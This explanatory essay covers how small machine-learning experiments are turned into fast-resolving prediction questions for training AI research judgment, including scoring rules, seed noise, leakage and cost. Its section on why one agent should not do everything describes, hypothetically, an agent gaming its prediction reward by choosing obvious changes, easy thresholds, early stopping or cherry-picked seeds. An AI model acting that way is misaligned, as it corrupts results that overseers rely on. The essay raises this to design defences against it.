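# Making fast-resolving research questions from small experiments to train AI research judgment

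## What are fast-resolving research questions, and why make them on purpose?

A fast-resolving research question is a question about an experiment's result that can be answered soon after it is asked, often within minutes or hours. For example, if a small language model trains on the same text with twice the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), will its final error be lower or higher? Anyone with a suitable graphics processor can find out the same afternoon. People who train AI systems want models that can tell which experiments are worth running, and a large supply of questions with quick, definite answers might be a way to teach that skill.

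Research judgment, which much of the literature calls research taste, is skill at deciding which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of this skill, distinguishes it from implementation, meaning writing code, debugging and running experiments. *You can't skip exploration* instead divides research output into how many experiments a researcher gets through, how much general insight each one yields, and how well the researcher chose them, which depends on taste and planning. On either account, two people with the same computers and coding ability can progress at very different speeds because one keeps picking experiments that teach her little.

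Jaffe and Sherburn compare models with human experts on eight research tasks. In each task, a "Researcher" (a model or a human expert) gets 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. The Researcher only describes experiments, and a second model, the same for everyone, writes and runs the code. If a model takes 20 hours to reach a score that the best human attempt reaches in 40, its multiplier is 2. The best of 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. So on this measure AI has already passed the best attempts of a small group of experts (24 people, at least two per task). But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, and much research is not like that.

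### Why judgment is harder to train than mathematics or code

Much of recent models' skill at mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes. In one common version, the model attempts the same problem several times, say sixteen. A program checks whether each attempt's final number matches the known answer, or whether its code passes the tests. A passing attempt earns a reward of 1 and a failing one earns 0. Training then adjusts the model so that the steps in above-average attempts become more likely and the steps in below-average ones less likely. If four of the sixteen succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The method doesn't require anyone to show the model how to solve the problems, but it does require many problems and a reliable checker. The model must also succeed on some attempts and fail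 on others, because if all sixteen rewards are the same, no attempt is above or below average.

Research judgment is hard to train with this recipe. In *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence*, shash42 points out that external rewards in science, such as whether a piece of work turned out to matter, come late and are noisy. A single large experiment can take months. shash42 contrasts this with well-specified problems like those of the ICPC, a university programming contest, where an OpenAI system solved every problem in 2025. A model that picked a research direction in January might learn the following winter whether the choice was good. That result would be only one of the thousands of data points training needs, and it would also depend on how well somebody carried out the work.

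Expert opinion is an unreliable substitute for a missing outcome. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, and estimated that two researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time before any discussion, which is close to chance. Letting researchers talk in pairs and keeping only the preferences they held with strong confidence raised agreement to 68%. Dropping near-ties as well left 92 pairs of proposals with 77% agreement. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the experts' choice on 60% of those pairs. A model trained on labels like these would learn to match the preferences of experts who often disagree, and the labels don't show whether the preferred proposals would have worked.

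People disagree about how much this gap matters. In a discussion on *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a thread of short posts by a researcher who has worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, one participant doubted that progress on hard-to-verify tasks would do much for AI software engineering, where checking the work does not seem to be the main obstacle. Another replied that AIs are much better placed to improve where checking is easy, so tasks with poor feedback are likely to be the bottleneck to an intelligence explosion, meaning a self-reinforcing acceleration of AI research. The two positions are partly compatible, because code usually comes with tests but there is no similar test for choosing next month's experiments.

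### Where questions with answers come from

One way around the problem is to ask many small questions with definite answers instead of one big question (was this direction wise?). In *AI systems with research taste*, thesephist (2025) wished for a system skilled at asking questions whose checkable answers are as useful as possible for reinforcement learning, much as a good teacher asks the right question at the right time. thesephist suspected that such a system might be much harder to build than one that solves problems well.

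A question resolves when its answer becomes known and someone can score the prediction. Forecasters have traditionally predicted world events, such as elections, prices, or whether a company will release a product before June. These questions take weeks or years to resolve, and a trainer can't produce more events on demand. Each event also happens only once, so if one given a 30% chance occurs, nobody can repeat it to check whether 30% was about right. The wording can be ambiguous too, for example when it's unclear whether a limited preview counts as a release. A trainer can shorten the wait by using events that took place after the model's training data ends, though hints of the answers may have slipped into the data anyway. Most world events also have little to do with choosing experiments.

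Published papers remove the delay because their results are already in, and there are a great many of them, but it is hard to get a clean answer out of one. *TastyBench* asks models to predict how fast a paper gathers citations, but acknowledges that this may be a flawed measure of quality. If the question is about the paper's actual finding, someone has to hide that finding first. This is difficult because introductions and methods sections often discuss results, as *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a write-up of the same benchmark, observes. The write-up describes an attempt to avoid this by giving the judging model short summaries of the technical approach instead. A model may also have read the paper and remember its results. In the discussion of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, one participant described testing for this by giving a model only the title and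 the list of authors and asking for every detail it could recall.

A published result may be wrong even if it is hidden from the predictor (a model asked to state an experiment's result without seeing it) and the predictor doesn't remember it. leogao, in *leogao's Shortform*, holds that most papers do not replicate and that most techniques look good only when compared with a weak baseline, the standard method used for comparison. Failed experiments are also rarely published, so a predictor that learns from papers partly learns what gets published. Still, according to *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), theories distilled from the literature predict later results better than a model's built-in knowledge does alone. That project itself, however, aims to predict the logged course of training runs, whether or not anyone published them.

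The remaining option is to run the experiment oneself. A manufactured question asks about the result of an experiment that someone runs to get the answer. The answer is available when the run ends, and the computing budget limits how many questions can be made. Small runs make a large number possible. *MLE-World* (2026), for example, trained a predictor on 497,056 programs. The experimenter also chooses what the question is about, and can repeat a run from a different random starting point to see how much the result varies by chance. The biggest advantage is that the experimenter can run both options. In most real decisions, nobody learns what the rejected option would have led to, and shash42 counts the ability to test such alternatives among the main reasons for training AI on science.

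These answers can be wrong too. leogao's rule is that a surprising result in one's own experiment is 80% likely to be a bug until proven otherwise, and agents that run thousands of experiments will also produce bugs. One remedy is to ask what a given program will do when it runs, so that the effects of any bug are part of the correct answer. *MLE-World* does this by predicting crashes as well as scores, and it predicted every crash caused by a syntax error, which is visible in the code itself. Asking the question this way makes the answer indisputable, but some of the reward then goes to spotting coding errors, which has little to do with telling good ideas from bad ones.

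### Scoring a prediction

Once the answer is known, the trainer needs a rule that turns a prediction into a reward. Marking yes-or-no predictions right or wrong discards information, because a predictor that is 55% sure gets the same mark as one that is 99% sure of the same answer. Asking for probabilities fixes this, provided that the scoring rule does not reward the predictor for overstating its confidence.

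The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a predictor gives an 80% chance that a change to a training recipe will reduce the model's error. The score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the change reduces the error and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not.

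Now suppose that 80% is what the predictor really believes. Its expected cost is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Claiming certainty would raise the expected cost to 0.20, and so would retreating to 60%. In general, if the predictor believes q and states p, its expected cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on what the predictor states, and the first vanishes only when p equals q, so the predictor minimizes its expected penalty by stating what it believes. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Many natural-looking rules lack it. For example, training with the absolute difference between probability and outcome as the penalty, instead of its square, would teach a predictor to overstate its confidence. If it believed 80%, its expected penalty would be 0.32 for saying 80% and only 0.20 for saying 100%.

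A proper scoring rule only ensures that honest forecasts score best. If one proposed change in five helps, a predictor that always answers 20% gets an average penalty of 0.16 without distinguishing between changes, so a score is meaningful only when compared with that baseline. Many manufactured questions do not require a probability. In *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), for instance, language models rank complete training recipes from the dataset and code alone, before any of the recipes are run.

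### The Tastularity argument and Greenblatt's proposal

The proposal to train research judgment this way came up in a debate about how fast AI could improve itself. Greenblatt and Mallen define a software-only singularity as growth with increasing returns that comes purely from AIs doing more of the AI software research, while the supply of computing power stays fixed. A commenter on Greenblatt's shortform applied the same reasoning to research judgment alone, in an argument headed *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*.

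The commenter starts from differences in people's research taste, which is roughly how much a researcher learns per experiment. The very best researchers seem to have perhaps ten times as much of it as those at the 90th percentile of their profession, even though the two groups have nearly the same brain size, experience and genes. The distribution also has a heavy tail, with a few people far above the rest and no sign of a ceiling. Since such small causes seem to produce such large differences, the commenter reasons that a human population trillions of times bigger would contain people at least ten times better than today's best. Some possible minds within a factor of a thousand of a human brain in size, experience and so on should be better still. Better taste leads fairly directly to faster progress, because a researcher needs less experimenting to make a given advance. With enough taste,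 a researcher could work out the next design from experiments that others had already done.

The last step is a feedback loop in which an automated researcher at the level of the top human experts doubles its own taste, then doubles it again. If the second doubling takes less time than the first, improvement keeps accelerating, at least until conditions change. The commenter calls this the Tastularity.

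The evidence about people is the weakest part of the argument. The tenfold gap is an impression, offered with a question mark, and heavy tails in scientific achievement can come from luck, funding and early success that attracts more success, as well as from taste. Even if there is plenty of room for judgment to improve beyond the human range, the runaway depends on whether better judgment leads to still better judgment faster than the remaining problems get harder. Differences among humans provide little evidence about how quickly those problems get harder.

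Jaffe and Sherburn's results bear on the first. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Putting that trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of AI progress, raises its probability of a "taste-only singularity" from 51% to 88%. They call the substitution naive, and it assumes both that the trend continues and that their tasks reflect research at the leading companies. Models are reaching expert-level results sooner, which is a real gain in judgment on short-feedback problems, but on their other measure, the quality of the final result regardless of the computing time used, models are improving no faster than before.

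In his reply to *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, Greenblatt accepted part of the argument. He agreed that improving taste gives AI developers another way to turn better algorithms into more research labour, and he raised his guess for the exponent of that conversion from 1.0 to about 1.3. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would then multiply research labour by about 2.5 instead of 2. He had no strong view of his own on the size of the effect. He thought training very good taste might be "somewhat tricky", though it did not seem that hard if one trained models on prediction.

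He proposed first training AIs to predict the results of experiments, then using the predictions to help estimate each candidate's value of information, meaning how much its result could improve later decisions, and running the experiments with the highest value. This means skipping an experiment when the predictor gives one outcome nearly all the probability, and running it when two outcomes are about equally likely and the next decision depends on which one is true. The second stage matters because research agents can already propose more experiments than they can run, as *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) notes.

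The main reason to expect this to work better for AIs than for people is that AIs can practice on many more experiments. Greenblatt observed that people can hardly practice on tens of thousands of experiments, but that this practice gives AIs relatively clean feedback. A researcher who predicted and checked one experiment every working day would need about 40 years to reach ten thousand, while a model could do that many in a single training run.

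He had in mind experiments "both small and large", but no company can run tens of thousands of experiments at frontier scale, the size and cost of the largest training runs at the leading AI companies. Nearly all the practice would have to come from small, cheap experiments, while good judgment saves the most money and time in decisions about big ones. The scheme therefore depends on whether a model that has become good at predicting cheap experiments is also better at predicting expensive ones.

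## How is a small experiment turned into a question with a known answer?

To make a question, an experimenter starts with a reference run, which is a training run without any changes. An agent proposes a change, a predictor commits to an answer, and then someone runs the changed version. The correct answer is the gain, meaning how much the change improves the score over the reference run. An experimenter who is careless at any step can end up with thousands of questions whose answers are random, obvious or already known to the predictor.

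In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) took 288 ideas through the whole procedure. They stopped any run that lasted more than 15 minutes, so experiments like these could supply many questions.

### From a reference run to a score

The reference run has to specify everything that the change doesn't alter. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, the reference run specifies the model, data, configuration, computing budget and evaluation. Without a set budget, the question of whether a bigger model helps has no definite answer, because the bigger model may do better after ten hours of training but worse after ten minutes.

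Bansal and colleagues used eight tasks from MLE-bench Lite, a set of past competitions from the website Kaggle. The tasks include identifying the author of a passage, predicting taxi fares and cleaning up scanned documents. For each task, they chose a starting program that scored near the middle of the public leaderboard, which left room for the score to rise or fall.

A language model then read the task, the program and its score, and proposed and implemented four changes to the program. It then proposed two follow-ups for each of the four new programs, making a tree of 12 ideas. Each proposal had to be a single change, specific enough for another engineer to implement from the description alone, without hinting at how the score might change. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each produced one tree for each of the 8 tasks, for a total of 288 ideas. Bansal and colleagues dropped 19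 because the run failed or a predictor gave no usable answer, and analysed the other 269. Each follow-up is compared with the program it modifies, so its gain measures only the latest change.

If every idea were a sensible improvement, a predictor could do well by always answering "better". Bansal and colleagues therefore asked for half of the ideas in each tree to improve the score and the other half to worsen it. The bad ideas had to be changes that a competent researcher might propose in good faith and that would worsen the score by a few percent. Sabotage, such as bugs or absurd settings, was not allowed. The proposers were often wrong about their own ideas. Of the ideas meant to improve the score, 88% of Fable 5.1's did, as did 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. Of the ideas meant to worsen it, 15% of those from Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra improved it, as did 27% of Kimi K3's.

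The predictor sees the task, the current code and score, the proposed change, and the exact lines of code it adds or removes. It must then predict the score after one run. Before the result is available, someone must seal the prediction by recording it where nobody can alter it. If the run has already happened, the experimenter can instead withhold the result, as long as the predictor cannot find it elsewhere.

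If the predictor sees the code, someone must implement the change before the prediction. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), research agents instead proposed small experiments from recent papers and gave each one a probability of success before anybody wrote the code. Forecasting at that stage is closer to what a researcher faces when planning, because the forecast has to allow for how somebody else will interpret the idea. The answer is more clear-cut, though, when the forecast is made from finished code.

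One of Bansal and colleagues' starting programs used word frequencies and logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and had a log loss of 0.432. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the program gives to the correct answer, so lower is better. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a second model and averaging the two sets of predictions. This change lowered the log loss to 0.361. The gain is 0.432 − 0.361 = 0.071, calculated so that positive always means better. This means the typical probability given to the correct answer (the geometric mean) rose from about 65% to about 70%.

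A gain of 0.071 in log loss is not comparable with a gain measured in dollars of taxi fare. Bansal and colleagues therefore divided each change by σ, the standard deviation of all the measured changes on the same task. If σ were 0.05 here (an invented figure), the gain would be 1.42σ. A prediction of 0.390 would imply a gain of 0.042, or 0.84σ, which is in the right direction but 0.58σ too small.

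With this scale, one disastrous idea can inflate σ and make every other change on the task look tiny. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose improvements and faced the same problem with rewards. They set each task's scale from the noise of its reference runs and the spread of predicted gains, then capped extreme values so that a few predictions could not dominate training.

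Each completed run leaves an experimental record that describes the setting, the change and the measured gain. The random seed and the records of failed runs are also worth keeping, because a later predictor can learn from both.

### How well models predicted the 269 ideas

Five models predicted the new score for every idea. For each model, Bansal and colleagues fitted a straight line to the predicted changes in score against the real changes. R² measures how closely the points follow the line, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect fit). The slope is how much the predicted change grows for each one-unit increase in the real change.

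| Predictor | R² | Slope | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

These predictions are already useful for choosing which ideas to run. If predictions and outcomes follow a bell curve, the idea a model ranks first will, on average, beat the average idea by √R² times as much as the best idea does. This fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3.

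The figures for direction are less impressive than they look. Averaged over the three proposers, about 67% of the attempts to improve the score succeeded, and about 81% of the attempts to worsen it did not improve it. Someone who knew only whether each idea was meant to improve or worsen the score would therefore be right about 74% of the time, more often than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The predictors did not have this information, and the proposers were told to hide it. But a strong model might recognise an idea that its proposer expected to fail, and Bansal and colleagues did not test for this.

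They also report that all five models underestimate large changes. When the real change was 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2σ on average and Kimi K3 about 0.5σ. Any honest predictor with incomplete information will show the same pattern, so it doesn't follow that the models should make bolder predictions. If one of ten similar-looking ideas will be a big success and nobody can tell which, the best prediction for each is a moderate gain, which will be too low for the one that succeeds.

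A better check is to fit the real change as a function of the predicted change. The slopes of the straight-line fits in the two directions multiply to R², so the slope of this fit is 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80 for Opus 5.5 and 0.13 / 0.21 ≈ 0.62 for Kimi K3. When Opus 5.5 predicts an extra 1σ, the real change is about 0.8σ larger on average. By this measure the predictions are slightly too large, and training the models to predict larger changes would make them less accurate.

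Results varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, while GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. There are only about 34 ideas per task, so the individual figures are rough. More reasoning helped the stronger models. Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised Opus 5.5 from 0.35 to 0.49 but made little difference to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

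### Different questions about the same run

The same experiment can supply several kinds of question, and they don't all teach the same thing.

| Format | Question in the log-loss example | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two | Will averaging two models beat some other proposed change? | Choosing between options |
| Direction | Will the log loss fall below 0.432? | Whether a change is worth keeping |
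| Size of gain | By how much will it fall? | Telling big improvements from small ones |
| Quantiles | What gain has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being too high a guess? | How uncertain the result is |
| Full program output | What will the program print? | How programs run and why they fail |

Questions that compare a pair are the easiest to produce in large numbers. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 18,438 pairs from 895 programs, so each program appears in about 41 pairs on average. Pairs also have a statistical advantage, because a lucky reference run makes every change look worse by the same amount. This can reverse the answer to "is this an improvement?" but not to "which of these two is better?".

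However, a predictor that learns only which program wins doesn't learn by how much. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the program more likely to win is the worse choice. One program always scores 0.6. The other scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and otherwise scores 0, so it wins more often, but its expected score is only about 0.31. Accuracy on pairs may also not carry over to longer lists. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a model that picked the better program in 61.3% of pairs found the best program in a longer list only 31.1% of the time. Its rank correlation, which measures how well predicted and actual orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was about 0.23.

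*Language Models as AI Research World Models* asks for the median gain, the value that the real gain is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The median does not reflect rare disasters, and sometimes misses even fairly common ones. Suppose a change improves the score by 0.02 in three runs out of five, but ruins training in the other two and lowers the score by 1.0. The median gain is +0.02, while the mean is about −0.39.

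Quantiles would bring the risk into view. The usual penalty for a predicted quantile q at level τ, when the real gain is g, is

τ(g − q) if g is at least q, and (1 − τ)(q − g) if g is smaller.

This is a proper scoring rule, so a predictor gets its best expected score by reporting the quantiles it actually believes. If the real gain is 0.071, a predictor that put its 90% quantile at 0.05 would lose 0.9 × 0.021 ≈ 0.019, while one that put it at 0.10 would lose only 0.1 × 0.029 ≈ 0.003. The penalty is larger for being too low because the real gain should exceed a 90% quantile only one time in ten. This seems the most informative numerical format for deciding which experiments to run, since an experiment is more valuable when its result is uncertain. But *Language Models as AI Research World Models* asks for only the 50% quantile, and Bansal and colleagues asked for a single score.

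A program's full output is the most detailed target to predict and the hardest to score. *MLE-World* uses a second language model to judge whether the predicted and real output would lead a programmer to make the same fix. This judge agreed with human labels on 96.7% of 120 test cases. Lee and colleagues argue that predicting the output adds no evidence about which program will win, because the prediction comes from the code and task description that the model already has. Training on whole logs can even do harm, because most of the text is about progress and only a few words give the score.

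Their theorem is correct, but it compares the best possible predictors. A real predictor with limited training might still learn more from a richer target. The evidence from *MLE-World* is mixed. A version trained to predict the score without the log was slightly more precise, with 90.0% of its scores close to the real ones, compared with 89.0% for the full version. But it gave a score for only 77.0% of the runs that had one, compared with 89.5% for the full version, and it gave no error messages to help with repairs. Lee and colleagues say they would have liked to compare training signals at matched scale. Without that comparison, it is hard to say which format builds the most judgment per experiment.

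### Effects smaller than the noise

Two runs of the same recipe rarely give the same score, even when they differ only in their random starting point. This variation is called seed noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares measuring it to measuring one object twice with a ruler before claiming that two objects differ in length. In that project, the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote, which reflects only the limited number of test questions.

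Comparing two single runs can give the wrong answer. For one small language model in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, three reference runs had a standard deviation of 0.0054 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If the changed version is equally noisy, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0054 ≈ 0.0077. If the noise is also normally distributed and a change really improves the score by 0.005, a single comparison will make the change look harmful about 26% of the time. Ten runs of each version would bring this below 2.5%. Running the reference many times and reusing the results across questions takes less compute, but noise in the single changed run would still give the wrong direction about 18% of the time.

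*Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a similar warning from 693 runs of unchanged code on a related benchmark, where a check with one seed would count about one in seven useless changes as an improvement. Its own 26 five-minute runs covered every combination of three changes to a training recipe, with several seeds for each. The seeds changed only the starting weights, and all the runs were on one computer, so even a careful noise estimate can leave out other sources of variation. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea once, so they can't tell how much of the shortfall in R² comes from noise that no predictor could have explained.

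The most common remedy is to throw out close calls. Zheng and colleagues discard ambiguous pairs. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) takes pairs of competing ideas from published papers and removes ties and any pair with results on fewer than three benchmarks. When Bansal and colleagues excluded changes smaller than 0.25σ, every model in their study got the direction right more often. This partial test of the remedy shows that the remaining questions are easier to answer, but not that they are better to train on.

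Discarding close calls removes "it makes no difference" from the possible answers, although it is often the true answer in research. A predictor trained without that answer will predict an effect for every change. This filter also favours lucky results, because a change with a small real effect passes only when noise exaggerates it. It might be better to keep these questions and add a third answer, "no difference larger than the noise", with the margin set before the run. This option is untested here, but repeating the reference run to find the margin is already routine.

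### Questions that are too easy or impossible

An obvious question teaches a model almost nothing, because every prediction gets the same reward. Agents that choose their own experiments propose many obvious ones. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers and collected 415 proposed experiments. Of these, 44% matched an experiment on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written from the paper alone. For one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of an argument in the paper's appendix.

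At the other extreme, some results depend on accidents that nobody could foresee. Questions about them are easy to confuse with questions that are merely hard, since predictors do badly on both. Repeating the run with different seeds can separate the two, because an answer that changes with the seed is one nobody could have known. Predictors can learn from the questions they get wrong even though the answer stays the same across seeds, and these may be the most valuable kind.

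A sensible filter would therefore ask several predictors each question, drop most of the questions that all of them answer correctly, and rerun the experiments behind those on which they disagree. It should keep some easy questions, or the predictor being trained will learn to expect surprises everywhere. Parts of this are in use. Bansal and colleagues mix good and bad ideas so that "better" is not a safe answer, and Lin and colleagues build on an algorithm that discards groups of attempts that all earn the same reward. But neither study compared training with and without a filter for difficulty.

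### Vague wording

A question is vague if two competent people could run different experiments and both claim to have answered it. Bansal and colleagues tested for this by having Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 implement the same 66 ideas. For 58 of them, the two results were within 0.25σ of each other, and for 25 they were identical. Most of the exceptions occurred because the idea left a choice open, such as which extra data to use, or because one model set its own time limit, stopped training early and fell back on a trivial prediction.

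This is encouraging, but 0.25σ is a generous margin because many ideas change the score by less than that, no matter who implements them. The remedy is to state exact settings or show the predictor the code. When Bansal and colleagues removed the code, R² fell for the three strongest models, though most of the differences were within the error bars.

The scoring rule can also be vague or wrong. When Wen and colleagues had people check questions that a language model had extracted from papers, the most common error was a wrong winning condition, such as treating a measure of error as if higher were better. The checking worked, though it took human labour. Over four rounds, the share of wrong labels that reviewers found fell from 11% to 2.5%. *MLE-World* uses a less laborious method and drops the 13,121 runs whose score is ambiguous.

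Thresholds need care because the answer to a question can depend on who chose them. In Kanke's study, each agent had to name a statistic and a threshold in advance, then forecast whether the result would pass. Four attempts tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, and reviewers read all four results as support for the idea. Three attempts passed with a threshold of 5 percentage points, while the fourth failed with a threshold of 8. A predictor trained on these questions would partly learn how ambitious the question-writer was. An experimenter could avoid this by setting every threshold with the same rule, for example at twice the seed noise, but Kanke's agents chose their own.

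### Duplicates and leaked answers

Agents repeat themselves, so a random split between training and test questions will put near-copies on both sides, and a predictor can then score well by remembering. For *MLE-World*, the researchers first merged programs that differed only in comments or formatting, which reduced 757,186 runs to 602,741. They then replaced variable names with placeholders and kept only test programs that had no match at least 90% similar. As a check, they also predicted each test program's result by copying the recorded result of the most similar training program. This gave the right type of error, or correctly no error, for 41.1% of test programs, compared with 86.4% for the trained predictor, so copying cannot explain most of the predictor's accuracy.

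Pairs need a stricter split between training and test data, because a new pair may contain two programs that were both in the training set. Lee and colleagues trained on 5,000 of Zheng and colleagues' pairs and tested on 12,438 others, but only 501 of the test pairs contained two programs that were absent from training. Accuracy was 79.4% overall and 71.5% on those 501. Before training, the model also did 6.4 points worse on them, so most of the drop is probably because those pairs are harder. Trees of ideas have a similar problem, because a follow-up shares most of its code with its parent. It would be safer to put each whole tree, or each whole task, in either the training set or the test set.

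Answers can also leak from the predictor's original training data. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues required each test pair to include an idea published after their model's training data ended, and they restricted the model's literature search to earlier papers. They also tested 35 ideas that had never been public. Accuracy was 77% on the published pairs and 63.6% on the unpublished ideas. The second set is small and may be harder, but the gap is still a reason to distrust scores on published work.

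A manufactured question mostly avoids this problem. But competitors have discussed Kaggle contests in public for years, and a model may have been trained on discussions of which tricks worked on the taxi data. Bansal and colleagues barred the implementing model from looking up such discussions, but they couldn't remove them from a predictor's training data. Training on them would raise the predictor's score without helping it much on a new problem. Using recent material is a better remedy, and Kanke used papers that had been public for only about two weeks to two months.

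Smaller clues can also reveal the answer, such as a file name or the habit of listing the winner first. Zheng and colleagues balanced how often the winner came first. Wen and colleagues asked every question in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. They also tested their system by attaching the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas, which largely did not fool it. The models in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) were also robust to changes of wording and passed tests for bias towards longer, newer or first-placed ideas. Such tests are easy to run and could be standard for any new set of questions.

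### Why the same agent should not do everything

If one agent writes the question, predicts the answer, runs the experiment and is rewarded for correct predictions, the easiest way to succeed is to propose changes with obvious results, such as setting the learning rate to zero. If that is forbidden, the agent can set a threshold that the result is sure to pass. It can also steer the result by stopping the run when it matches the prediction, or by running several seeds and reporting the one that matches. The agent can learn to do all this without intending to cheat, because its own training rewards whatever raises the score.

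The obvious remedy is to divide the work among several models. Lin and colleagues use one model to propose changes, another to build them and a third to predict the gains. Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark separates the Researcher from the model that writes the code. Kanke also hides the forecast, the ranking and the proposer's name from the model that runs the experiment. Afterwards, Kanke deletes the submitted results and reruns the evaluation on a new machine. This would expose an invented number but not code that measures the wrong thing, so three other models check whether the experiment was valid and matched its description.

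Forecasts seem to lose little accuracy when the forecaster did not design the experiments. Kanke found that agents who had read the literature and designed the experiments did not forecast measurably better than a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the registered experiments.

There is less evidence about how much harm is prevented by separating the role of proposing ideas from that of predicting their results. Bansal and colleagues had models predict the results of their own ideas and found no favouritism. Predictions for a model's own ideas were 0.01σ more optimistic, relative to other models, with a 95% interval from −0.06σ to 0.08σ. But those models were not rewarded for correct predictions. Such rewards in training create the incentive to exploit having both roles, and neither Kanke nor Bansal and colleagues compared separate and combined roles under that condition.

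Even with separate agents, the proposer needs a suitable reward. Rewarding it when the predictor succeeds encourages easy questions, and rewarding it when the predictor fails encourages impossible ones. Lin and colleagues reward proposals for their predicted gain, rank repeated proposals below every valid one, and give the minimum reward to those that the builder cannot implement. That suits a system meant to find improvements. To teach prediction, it would make more sense to reward questions on which predictors disagree but repeated runs give the same answer, though checking this requires running each experiment more than once.

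## What does each question cost, and how many can be made?

The cost of an answer depends mostly on the length of the run behind it. At $3 for an hour on one H100, a five-minute training run costs 25 cents. In an Amazon-led collection of experiments, an average run of reinforcement learning on code costs about $1,200. In general,

cost per answer = (cost of one run × number of repeats) / questions drawn from each run.

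Suppose an experimenter tries 100 changes to the same reference run, at five minutes each. Asking whether each change helped gives 100 questions, and each answer costs 25 cents, or 75 cents with three repeats to reduce seed noise. Comparing the changes with each other gives 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 questions, one per pair. The 100 single runs needed to answer them cost $25, or about half a cent per answer.

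However, the experimenter has only 100 independent results. If change A beats B and B beats C, we already know that A beats C. A ranking of 100 results carries at most log₂(100!) ≈ 525 bits of information, as much as 525 independent yes-or-no answers. One lucky run can also distort the 99 comparisons that include it.

Overlapping pairs also make test scores look more precise than they are. If a predictor is right on 60% of 4,950 independent questions, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points. But the 4,950 pairs from 100 runs include at most 50 with no run in common, and 50 independent questions would give a standard error of 6.9 points. The true standard error for the 4,950 pairs is between the two. A large count of pairs, like Zheng and colleagues', is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs.

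Other questions take many runs to answer. The agents in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) sometimes tested new optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a model's weights) without first retuning the learning rate, so they may have rejected good ones. A fair comparison of two optimizers, with five learning rates for each and three seeds per learning rate, takes 30 runs. That adds up to 2.5 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) if each run lasts five minutes on one GPU, or 1,950 if each run takes 65 GPU-hours.

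### Fresh runs, lookup tables and public logs

Fresh runs let the experimenter ask about any change an agent can implement. But each new result requires a full run, and some runs produce no result. Bansal and colleagues had to drop some ideas, which raised the cost of each usable answer by about 7%.

A lookup table stores the results of finished runs, which a model can query repeatedly during training. *AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called LLMConfig-Gym, which was built from over a million GPU-hours of experiments and returns a result within seconds. Spread over a million queries, the original computing is about one GPU-hour per query, and over ten million queries it is about six GPU-minutes. Repeating a query adds no evidence, though, because the table returns the same number with the same noise in it. The table also has no results for settings that nobody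 ran. If an agent proposes one, LLMConfig-Gym substitutes the valid setting whose text matches most closely. This is reasonable for correcting a small formatting error in a list of layer sizes, but it would not work for a new idea that needs new code.

Using public training logs takes no new computing, but someone has to find the usable ones. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* started with 47,929 models listed on the Hugging Face Hub, a site for sharing models, found 14,370 eligible repositories with a saved training history, and parsed 4,503 of them. These and logs from other sources yielded a test set of 682 runs, with forecasts at eight points in each run, for a total of 5,456 targets. Runs with a shared training history were grouped together when calculating error bars.

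The questions answerable from a log depend on what its owner chose to change and record. The test set includes 232 community runs by 184 authors, and nobody controlled what varied between them, so it is hard to tell which choice caused which difference. An experimenter who makes fresh runs can change one thing at a time, and can also publish the logs for others to use, as Prime Intellect did with about 10,000 runs.

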